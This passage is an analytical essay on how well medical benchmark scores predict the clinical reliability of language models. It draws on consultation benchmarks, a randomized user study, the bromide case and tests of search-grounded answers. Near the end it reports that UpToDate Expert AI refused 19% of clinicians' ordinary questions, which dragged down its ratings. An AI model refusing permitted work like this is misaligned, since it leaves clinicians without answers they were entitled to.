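This is close to Opus 5's actual result, although such a model would omit only about one item per case. The 29.4% therefore means that Opus 5 usually left out at least one thing a clinician had marked as necessary, not that it handled seven in ten patients badly. Some of those omissions could be dangerous and others trivial, but the score counts them equally. Fang and colleagues also give no pass rate for human doctors, who might miss items on these lists too.

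The turn limit accounts for little of Opus 5's shortfall. On a subset of 50 cases, removing the limit raised its pass rate from 34% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Grok-4.7 rose from 22% to 50% with a 45-turn limit but reached only 30% with no limit, so results on 50 cases are evidently unstable.

Progress between model generations is clearer on the full set of cases, where Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.8% and Opus 5 passed 29.4%. Training on good examples also helps. Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,235 successful consultations and tested it on 50 unseen cases. Its average coverage of must-ask topics rose from 39.7% to 77.5%, and its pass rate rose from 0% to 8%. One consultation it passed after further training contained incoherent statements, so a pass does not guarantee a usable conversation.

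Conversation can make diagnosis easier. Fang and colleagues also gave some models a full intake record, listing the patient's complaint, history, medicines, allergies and family history, and asked for a diagnosis straight away. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation than from the record, and GPT-5.4-mini did 8.7 points better. This is probably because the record contained only what a patient would report at intake, while in conversation a model could follow up a symptom or order a test.

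DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score instead fell from 63.9% with the record to 29.4% in conversation. It trailed GPT-5.4 by only about three points with the record, but by 51 points in conversation. It covered 87.8% of the must-ask topics, so asking too little can't be the main reason it failed. It may have had trouble interpreting the answers or using the command interface, but the scores do not distinguish these explanations. In either case, a test based on written records would have missed the problem.

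KlinikeBench provides almost no evidence about drug interactions, because its command for checking them returns a mock response. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) is a better source, with errors collected from simulated consultations. In one consultation, a patient with anxiety mentioned taking ibuprofen. The model proposed sertraline or a similar antidepressant and stated that there were no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the gut.

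The team then turned such mistakes into single questions containing the necessary facts. Of 24 doctor-approved questions on drug interactions, GPT-5 answered 14 correctly, GPT-5.2 nine and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already failed, so these scores do not estimate ordinary error rates. But if a model still makes the mistake when it has all the facts in one message, better questioning would not fix the problem.

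### The Oxford study of real users

In KlinikeBench and CRAFT-MD, the consultation ends when the model gives its diagnosis. A real user still has to understand the answer and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this step in a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right next step for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each situation should consider. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web), or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each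 participant played the patient in up to two scenarios.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right next step about as often as the participants who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

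Some of the difference arose because users gave the models less information than the written scenarios had. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. In one scenario, a patient has a bleed around the brain. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

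Even more was lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models did so in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which only 34% were relevant, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also acting, for £2.25, whereas people with real symptoms might try harder or panic. But these objections apply equally to the control group, so they do not explain why access to a chatbot failed to help.

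The age of the models matters more, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and all three models are now several generations old. GPT-4o passed 3.9% of the KlinikeBench cases and GPT-6 Astra passed 24.3%, so a current model would probably get more information out of users. That would reduce the first loss, but it would reduce the second only if the model also explained its conclusion more clearly. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the people using them would do any better.

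The study also compared the models' exam scores with the results of real users. The researchers gave the three models 236 MedQA questions, chosen for each scenario because they mentioned the same conditions. A model's score on these questions was largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used it for the same scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

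### How far simulated patients stand in for real ones

Medical schools' practical exams use actors, called standardized patients, to play patients. Using a language model instead takes much less time. Johri and colleagues estimated that 10,000 simulated conversations took two or three days of computing and about 16 hours of expert review, whereas human testers would have needed about 500 hours to play the patients and experts another 650 to assess the conversations.

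Researchers often check whether a simulated patient answers accurately. CRAFT-MD's patient almost never contradicted its vignette and gave relevant, complete answers 94% of the time. *ProMed* (2025) describes its simulated patients as reliable because they scored highly for relevance and factual consistency. By default, these patients answer from a complete list of the facts. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and do not know which details matter, so a perfectly accurate patient is unrealistic in one respect.

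Fajardo V., Proniakin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPI*, criticise earlier simulated patients for being too cooperative or revealing key facts too early. Their own simulated patients have memories and changing emotions that influence what they withhold. Researchers still need to compare such patients with real people. *PSI-Bench* (2026) does this for simulated patients with depression and reports several ways in which they behave differently from human patients.

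Fang and colleagues asked 30 clinicians to rate conversations without knowing their source. KlinikeBench's simulated patients scored 3.76 out of 5 for resembling a human, compared with 3.45 for reference conversations adapted from patient records. Clinicians found the dialogues believable, but the ratings don't establish that simulated patients leave out the same things as real ones, because a clinician reading a transcript can't tell what a real patient would have failed to mention.

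The score also clearly depends on which model plays the patient, though some of the variation is chance. On 50 cases, Claude Opus 5 passed 24% when GPT-5.4-mini played the patient and 38% when GPT-5.4 did. Fang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini for their main results, and four of the eight models they compared, including Opus 5, had their lowest score with it.

The Oxford study contains the most direct test of the method. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations on the same ten scenarios. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users. Their results were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right next step either in all ten attempts or in none.

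The simulation also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher on choosing the next step, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. GPT-4o with a short prompt is a crude simulator by current standards, and a newer one might predict real users better. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison with current models and patients like those in KlinikeBench. Until then, simulated consultations are good evidence that a model fails to ask an important question, but poor evidence that the public would be safe using it.

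### The bromide case

A real patient's conversation with a chatbot became widely known in August 2025, when Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He told the doctors he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric care.

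His blood tests appeared to show a very high chloride level, but bromide can interfere with the test and cause such a reading. After consulting poison specialists, the doctors suspected bromide poisoning. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online and eaten it for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital.

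The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they will never know exactly what it told him. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. The patient said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors thought this probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

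The case is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT recommended eating bromide. It does show how an answer that is acceptable in chemistry can become dangerous when the model has no information about the user's purpose. Asking about it might have prevented the harm. The man also withheld the crucial fact from his doctors at first, but they could detect a problem from blood tests, which the chatbot did not have.

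In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth describes putting the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots. None repeated the bromide mistake, and Illingworth judged the answers good except for their omissions.

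## Does a high exam score show clinical reliability?

A model is clinically reliable if it gives safe and sufficiently complete answers across the cases, wordings and users it encounters in practice, and if its severe errors are rare. An accurate explanation of the warfarin interaction is still unreliable if it leaves out the advice that the daughter should have her mother's INR tested.

The inference from a high exam score to clinical reliability rests on four premises:

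1. The score reflects medical knowledge and not skill at taking tests.
2. A model that can choose the right option also uses that knowledge when it writes a free answer.
3. High average accuracy keeps severe errors rare.
4. A high score predicts for a model what it predicts for a doctor.

If one of these fails, the model may still be safe, but its exam score is weaker evidence that it is.

### An exam on an organ that does not exist

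In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested models on material they could not have learned beforehand. A physician invented a gland called the Glianorex and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, for a total of 488. The tested models answered the questions in English and French without seeing the textbooks.

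Random guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 64%, while two physicians who had passed part of the USMLE in the previous five years each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions.

The models evidently used clues in the wording. When the researchers deleted the questions and gave DeepSeek-V3 only the four options, it still picked the right one 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% with the questions included. In its written reasoning, it favoured options that were very specific or that resembled the way examiners phrase correct answers, and it did not simply choose the longest. It also reasoned by analogy with real autoimmune diseases, which occasionally led it to the right answer. These analogies rely on medical knowledge, so test-taking skill does not account for the whole 64%.

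Language models wrote the questions, and they may leave clearer clues than professional examiners do. Even so, the result allows a rough estimate of how far clues could inflate a real score. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and gets 64% of the others right from clues. Its score is then

k + 0.64 × (1 − k).

Med-PaLM could have reached its 67.2% in 2022 by answering only about 9% of the questions from medical knowledge and using test-taking skill on the rest. The best model in *From Small to Large* scored 94.7% in 2026, which would require answering about 85% from knowledge. Newer models may be better at spotting clues, which would lower the 85% estimate, but real exams probably contain fewer clues, which would raise both estimates. Test-taking skill might therefore explain much of an early model's score, but probably only a small part of a current model's.

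### Changed options and memorised answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the least, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%.

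Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiar answer patterns. But the change also makes the questions harder, because a model must now be sure that three tempting options are all wrong instead of just finding the best of four. People may find that harder too, but the researchers did not test any. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and the two that reason at length before answering lost the least accuracy, so current models would probably lose less.

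The skill does matter in practice, because a doctor may ask whether to lower the warfarin dose or switch the antibiotic when the best answer is neither. Drug names also vary outside exams. Griot and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which swapping brand and generic names lowered models' scores by up to 10%.

Models may also have memorised some answers. MedQA's questions and answer key have been public since 2020, so developers could easily have included them in training text by accident. In 2024, Saab and colleagues at Google had doctors recheck the test questions. The doctors judged about 7% unfit for use because they lacked information, had a wrong answer in the key or had more than one defensible answer. A model is very unlikely to get a perfect score on such a test through medical knowledge alone. OpenEvidence's Darwin may have learned some of the key, unless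 the company corrected or removed the faulty questions.

Memorisation does not explain all high scores, however. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 licensing exams. The 2025 questions had little time to enter training text. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made about 22 errors. If half the questions were from 2025 and all the errors were among them, it still got 94% of those questions right.

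### From choosing an option to writing an answer

Models can often use the knowledge they show on exams to answer open questions, and GPT-5.1 did well on Kudaş's open questions about transplant drugs. But GPT-4 was much less accurate when Johri and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from their cases.

Exam scores predict performance less well on tasks that differ more from an exam. Kanithi and colleagues found that a model's results on exam questions did not predict its results on clinical calculations or database queries. Errors in the calculation benchmark, which Krohn-Grimberghe later corrected, may explain part of the gap between exam and calculation results. In summaries and clinical notes, gpt-oss-120b was the most likely of the ten best models to add information that was not in the source, despite its strong reasoning. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often failed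 at a different safety task, finding factual errors in a patient's notes.

The exam does not test everything an open-ended answer needs. Multiple-choice questions do not require a model to produce references, so even a perfect score is no evidence that its references exist. They also do not require the model to collect the facts before choosing a diagnosis. In KlinikeBench's consultations, Claude Opus 5 usually found the right diagnosis, but in most cases it omitted something the clinicians required.

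### HealthBench and what its criteria reward

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to grade free answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria describing what a good reply should contain and which faults it should avoid. Each criterion carries up to ten points, positive or negative, and a model judge decides which ones the reply meets:

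score = (points for good features present − points for faults present) / points for all possible good features

For example, the criteria for the reply to the daughter might award 10 points for telling her to call the prescriber today, 8 for recommending an early INR test, 8 for listing signs of serious bleeding, 7 for asking about the knee medicine and 5 for plain language. They might deduct 10 points for telling her to stop the warfarin without medical advice. A reply that did all six would score (38 − 10)/38, or 74%.

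HealthBench's criteria, unlike an exam's, reward a model for asking questions, explaining urgency and covering everything important. But the reply in the example would score far above the current average for a leading model, even though it contains an instruction that could cause a stroke. An average HealthBench score does not measure how often models give such instructions.

OpenAI later added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks which it selected from 15,079 conversations between physicians and a chatbot (*MDIA*, 2026). The tasks involve advice on patient care, documentation and medical research, and include deliberate attempts to make the model fail. In 115 of them, the clinician refines the question in a second message. As in the original benchmark, physicians wrote separate criteria for each case (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

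OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company corrected in late September, gives these scores out of 100:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult cases) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several doctors agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

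OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score of 68.2 dropped by about 3.5 points (1.47 × 1,185/500).

The same model scores 36.6 on one version and 95.5 on another, so none of these numbers is the percentage of safe answers. OpenAI also believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where flaws in the grading hide further improvement, and recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing new models. OpenAI wrote both benchmarks and develops the models in the table, which is a reason to want independent tests as well.

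### How often do models get health facts wrong?

OpenAI mostly announces how much its hallucination rates have fallen. Its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for free users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the company chose prompts on which models were likely to fail, and that a model judge with web access looked for the errors.

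OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use, automatic monitors flagged a possible factual problem in 71% fewer health responses in June than two months earlier.

These are large improvements, and the monitoring result is valuable because it covers questions people actually ask. But a 68% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 16% or from 5% to 1.6%, which have very different implications for patients. The internal test also combines medicine with law and finance, so the improvement in medical answers alone may be larger or smaller.

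Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists absolute rates from February 2026, apparently as percentages of individual claims. For GPT-5.2-High, the checks refuted 2.37% of claims and could not settle another 2.78%. For the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M3, they refuted 2.45% of claims after training that rewarded factual accuracy, compared with 4.68% without it. This fits *MedAgent-R1*'s evidence that rewards affect how often a model makes unsupported claims.

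### Why a high average does not keep severe errors rare

An error rate of 2% or 3% per claim sounds low, but a detailed medical answer makes many claims. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each 97% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

Nearly half of such answers would contain at least one error. For 95% of answers to be error-free, each claim would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

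The claims in an answer are not independent. A model that has mistaken Monomil XL for an opioid will probably make several false claims about it in the same answer, so errors cluster and more answers are error-free. If all 20 claims were always right or wrong together, 97% of answers would be error-free. The true figure is probably between 54% and 97%. Many of the errors would also be harmless, such as a wrong publication year.

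Severe errors are harder to measure because they are rarer. Suppose a model answers 500 test questions without a severe error. If its true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.6%.

A perfect score on 500 questions is therefore compatible with a rate of one severe error in 167 answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 questions without a severe error. Even a perfect score on all 1,273 MedQA questions would only put the upper limit on the severe error rate at about 0.24%, and that limit would apply to exam questions, not to patients' messages.

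Both calculations treat every question as equally risky, but a model may fail more often where the stakes are highest. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a test in which crisis-line alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but were missing from some higher-risk ones. An exam score would not reveal this pattern, because a dangerous mistake loses the same single point as a trivial one.

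### NOHARM: measuring severe errors directly

Wu and colleagues designed NOHARM to count potentially harmful errors in advice on real cases. They began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice about a patient. They selected 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect the patients' privacy. For each case, specialists approved ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, which produced 1,000 variants.

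To build the answer key, the team asked eight language models for good and bad ways to manage each patient. They condensed the suggestions into 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A model that leaves out an action rated 7 or higher makes an error of omission, and one that recommends an action rated 3 or lower makes an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

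The tested system writes its advice as free text, and a model judge matches it against the list. The judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

The 2026 version covers 20 leading language models and four clinical products that search the literature. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Multiple-choice exams are poorly suited to detecting omissions because they usually list the necessary action among the options.

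All models also did worse on the variants, although the right advice was the same. An exam normally presents each case only one way, so it can't measure this kind of instability.

In NOHARM, the four clinical products had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they outperformed the four best general models. Vishwanath and colleagues had found the reverse with exam questions and health conversations. A prompt asking for complete advice helped the general models in NOHARM but made the clinical products worse, probably because the products' developers had already given them similar instructions. The clinical products still led under every prompt. But they did worse when the researchers typed some cases in by hand than when access was automated, so users may not get the quality that the ranking suggests.

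NOHARM measures the harm that could follow if someone carried out the advice and did nothing else. A doctor would often supply what the model omitted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge was strict about actions that an answer implied but did not state. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to seek help but rarely urgent, so the rates may not apply to routine questions or emergencies. Most of the raters' experience came from academic hospitals. The researchers did not check citations, so a system could rank first while citing the wrong papers.

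The study's first version, from 2025, contains the most direct test of whether benchmark scores predict safe advice. Models' safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 with their scores on existing tests of general ability and medical knowledge. Squared, those correlations mean that the existing tests accounted for about 40% of the variation in safety scores. An exam score is therefore informative, but two models with similar scores can differ greatly in how safe their advice is.

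### What exam scores predict for doctors

Doctors' exam scores predict how their patients fare. Norcini and colleagues (2014) examined about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania under doctors who had graduated from medical schools abroad. For every 20 additional points a doctor had scored on the clinical knowledge part of Step 2, patients' risk of death was about 4% lower. Gray and colleagues (2024) found that elderly patients of newly trained hospital doctors were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission if their doctor had scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam rather than the bottom quarter. An 8% reduction would mean, for example, 32 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 35.

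Gray and colleagues also found no clear link between deaths and the ratings that supervisors had given the same doctors during training. This is good evidence for written exams, and it might seem to suggest that supervised training adds little to what an exam measures.

But every doctor in both studies had completed that training. The studies show that among people who have already learned to examine patients, notice what is missing and call for help, those with higher scores do somewhat better. They do not show how someone with a high score and no training would perform. Training programmes also hold back or dismiss some doctors whose work is unsafe, and those doctors would not appear in the data.

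An exam score may also be more informative about a doctor than about a model, because a doctor's knowledge, judgement and communication tend to improve together over years of study and practice. Developers can raise a model's exam score without improving its other abilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.4 at diagnosing from a written record but did far worse in conversation. In the Oxford study, a model's exam results were largely unrelated to how well people did when they used it.

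Griot and colleagues recommend testing models in clinical trials, as developers do with drugs and medical devices. They give the example of a trial that tests whether using a particular model to recommend intravenous feeding reduces deaths among hospital patients with neck cancer. Such trials would provide the kind of evidence about models that Norcini and Gray provided about doctors.

### The case for trusting the trend

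Many answers still require exam knowledge. A model that has not learned that trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole raises the INR can warn the daughter only if it looks the interaction up. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject a model for closed-book use, even though a high score is not enough to approve one.

Exam scores and the quality of open-ended answers have also risen together since 2023. The best models of 2026 beat their predecessors in KlinikeBench's consultations as well as on MedQA, and OpenAI reports large reductions in factual errors. The trend is less useful for choosing among current models, because they differ by only a few points on the exam.

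Defenders can also point out that doctors make mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. In another comparison, OpenAI had physicians answer health questions with internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's higher than those the first group had written. The panel also found that the model's responses less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed information. OpenAI designed both comparisons, and written replies exclude much of what a doctor does in person. Still, the comparisons measure open-ended answers directly, so they are much better evidence for using a model than an exam score is.

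The strongest argument is that having no advice can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues calculated that taking no action could cause severe harm in 37% of NOHARM cases. Every language model they tested had a lower rate, ranging from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. The worst system's rate was only about a third lower than the rate for doing nothing, so acting on its advice alone would still leave much of the danger in place.

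The 37% comes from cases in which a doctor had already decided that specialist advice was needed, so doing nothing would usually be less dangerous for everyday chatbot questions. Most people also have other options, and in the Oxford study the control group did at least as well with those as the other participants did with older chatbots. If the daughter can ring a pharmacist, that call is the right comparison for the chatbot. But if she can't reach one before her mother's next tablet, a model that recognises the interaction and tells her to seek urgent advice could prevent a serious bleed, even if it also gets a reference wrong.

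## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

Grounding a model means making it base its answer on documents supplied or retrieved for the question, which can make its advice and references more dependable. In the usual form, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds the documents. OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI, and general chatbots with web search on all work this way.

### From question to cited answer

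The model or a simple program first turns the user's message into a search query, and bad search terms make every later step worse. PubMed normally returns only records that match every term, so searching for a whole sentence often returns nothing. A search for "Bactrim" may miss papers that use only the generic name.

A search engine then ranks the documents. Keyword search favours documents that share rare words with the query. Semantic search turns the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and favours the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can find a paper that uses different words, but it may also return one that is merely similar, such as a study of the same antibiotic with a different blood thinner. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, merge the two rankings with a standard method called reciprocal rank fusion.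 With the usual constant of 60, a document's score is

1 / (60 + rank by keywords) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning).

A document that ranks third by both keywords and meaning scores 0.0317, higher than the 0.0307 for one that ranks first by keywords and tenth by meaning.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software keeps the top few documents and discards the rest. It may discard the passage that matters or keep one from an outdated or retracted paper, and the model may not detect the problem. According to a BMJ blog post, ChatGPT never mentioned a retraction when researchers asked it to analyse 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers.

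The model writes its answer from the question and the selected passages, but its training still influences every token. It can misread a passage, fill a gap from memory or rely on an irrelevant passage. Ning and colleagues describe a model that answered a question correctly without documents but incorrectly after reading some.

The last step is adding the references. In a careful design, the model cites each passage by a label such as "Doc 3", and a program fills in the authors and PMID from the database record. This largely prevents invented papers and garbled author lists, though the model can still attach the wrong label to a sentence. Other systems write the answer first and then look for a paper that supports it. If the answer is wrong, they may still find a paper that seems to agree with it.

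### What better searching adds

Saglain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, tested how much the search itself matters. The study, from October, used 100 claims from SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims written by experts. SciFact labels each claim according to whether particular abstracts support it, contradict it or do not contain enough information to decide. Two small Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had to choose the label and cite PMIDs. Saglain ran each model in four set-ups:

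- It answered closed-book, from memory alone.
- A program ran one PubMed search using the claim's own words and gave the model the top five abstracts.
- The model wrote its own PubMed queries, with up to four searches per claim.
- The model received the abstracts on which SciFact's label was based, with no need to search.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Gemini 3.1 and the second for Gemini 3.5. The last two columns show Saglain's percentages converted into numbers of claims.

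| Set-up | Right paper found | Correct out of 100 | Correct on the 64 claims labelled "support" or "contradict" | Correct on the 36 claims labelled "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | – | 55 / 59 | 53 / 53 | 2 / 6 |
| One search, claim's own words | 6% / 6% | 53 / 49 | 27 / 20 | 26 / 29 |
| Self-written queries | 19% / 20% | 62 / 62 | 50 / 47 | 12 / 15 |
| Right abstracts supplied | – | 86 / 79 | 58 / 48 | 28 / 31 |

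The single search found the right paper for only four of the 64 claims that had one. Given mostly irrelevant abstracts, the models answered "not enough information" for 59% and 70% of all claims, although that label was correct for only 36%. When the models wrote their own queries, they used a few key terms, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", and found the right paper about three times as often. But Gemini 3.1 stopped after one search for 71% of claims, and Gemini 3.5 did so for 55%.

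The differences in accuracy among the three realistic set-ups were not statistically significant. For example, Gemini 3.1 got 13 claims right with its own queries that it got wrong from memory, and the reverse happened for six claims. If searching made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 17% of the time. Only the gap between self-written queries and supplied abstracts, 24 points for one model and 17 for the other, was statistically significant.

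Saglain concludes that the main bottleneck is retrieval, not reasoning. The breakdown by label makes this less certain. Sixteen of the 24 points, and 16 of the 17, came from claims labelled "not enough information". That label means SciFact's chosen abstracts do not settle the claim. Another paper in PubMed might, and a model that found it and answered "support" would lose the point for a good answer. Saglain acknowledges that some apparent errors may reflect different or newer evidence. On the other 64 claims, both models did slightly better from memory than with their own searches.

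Searching made a much clearer difference to the citations. From memory, the two models cited 335 PMIDs, of which 327 existed. A model judge from another company, Qwen3.8-27B, rated only three of the 327 as relevant to the claims they were cited for. For example, one model cited "The proper eyeglasses for children" for a claim about how immune signalling molecules regulate each other. When the models searched using queries they wrote themselves, 269 of 399 citations (67%) were relevant.

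In a test on 50 known cases, the judge accepted 21 of 25 correct abstracts and none of 25 mismatched ones, so it can't have missed many relevant papers. But it assessed only whether a paper studied the relationship in the claim, not whether the paper supported the model's verdict, so fewer than 67% of the citations may be fully sound. Because the models almost never cited papers outside the search results, most of the remaining third were real search results that the model should have ignored.

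### Do clinical search tools beat general models?

The companies behind clinical search tools present them as more dependable than general chatbots. Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York first released their study in December 2025, using only MedQA and HealthBench as tests. For the version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, they tested newer models and added 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's own GPT system during their work. The scores below come from Dennstädt's article *Medicine*, written for the German technology site heise.

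| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 prompts, out of 100) | Clinicians' questions (100, scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions in 500. The gap was wider on the other two tests, but those tests do not compare searching with memory because the researchers gave the general models search tools too, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

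One reviewer objected that OpenAI had written HealthBench, an OpenAI model had done all the grading, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The team replaced the single judge with a panel of three models, but these were the same general models it was testing. It also added the clinicians' questions and, after a second round of review, agreed that physicians' ratings of the answers to those questions should be the main evidence.

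Twelve US physicians gave those ratings without knowing which system had written each answer, with three physicians per answer. They agreed only weakly about individual answers, usually differing by no more than one point, but all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools. OpenEvidence averaged just 2.84 for clarity. UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark of 1, UpToDate's other answers averaged

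(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 = 3.68,

which is about level with the general models. UpToDate's low score may therefore mostly reflect how often it declined to answer.

The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations, but 100 questions are too few to reveal a modest difference in rare errors. In notes on low-scoring answers, they reported missing safety-critical information 12 times for OpenEvidence, three times for UpToDate and two to four times for each general model. This is hard to reconcile with NOHARM, where most severe errors were omissions and the clinical search tools ranked first. The notes were optional, so they are weaker evidence than NOHARM's counts.

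OpenEvidence called for a retraction and, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests. The company also complained that HealthBench had marked one of OpenEvidence's answers down by 20% for lacking a particular email header. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski points out that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam.

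The company objects that general models may have seen the test questions in training. This objection applies to MedQA and HealthBench, but not to the clinicians' questions, which were never public. However, the researchers released only a sample of those questions, so UpToDate reasonably complains that outsiders cannot reproduce the result.

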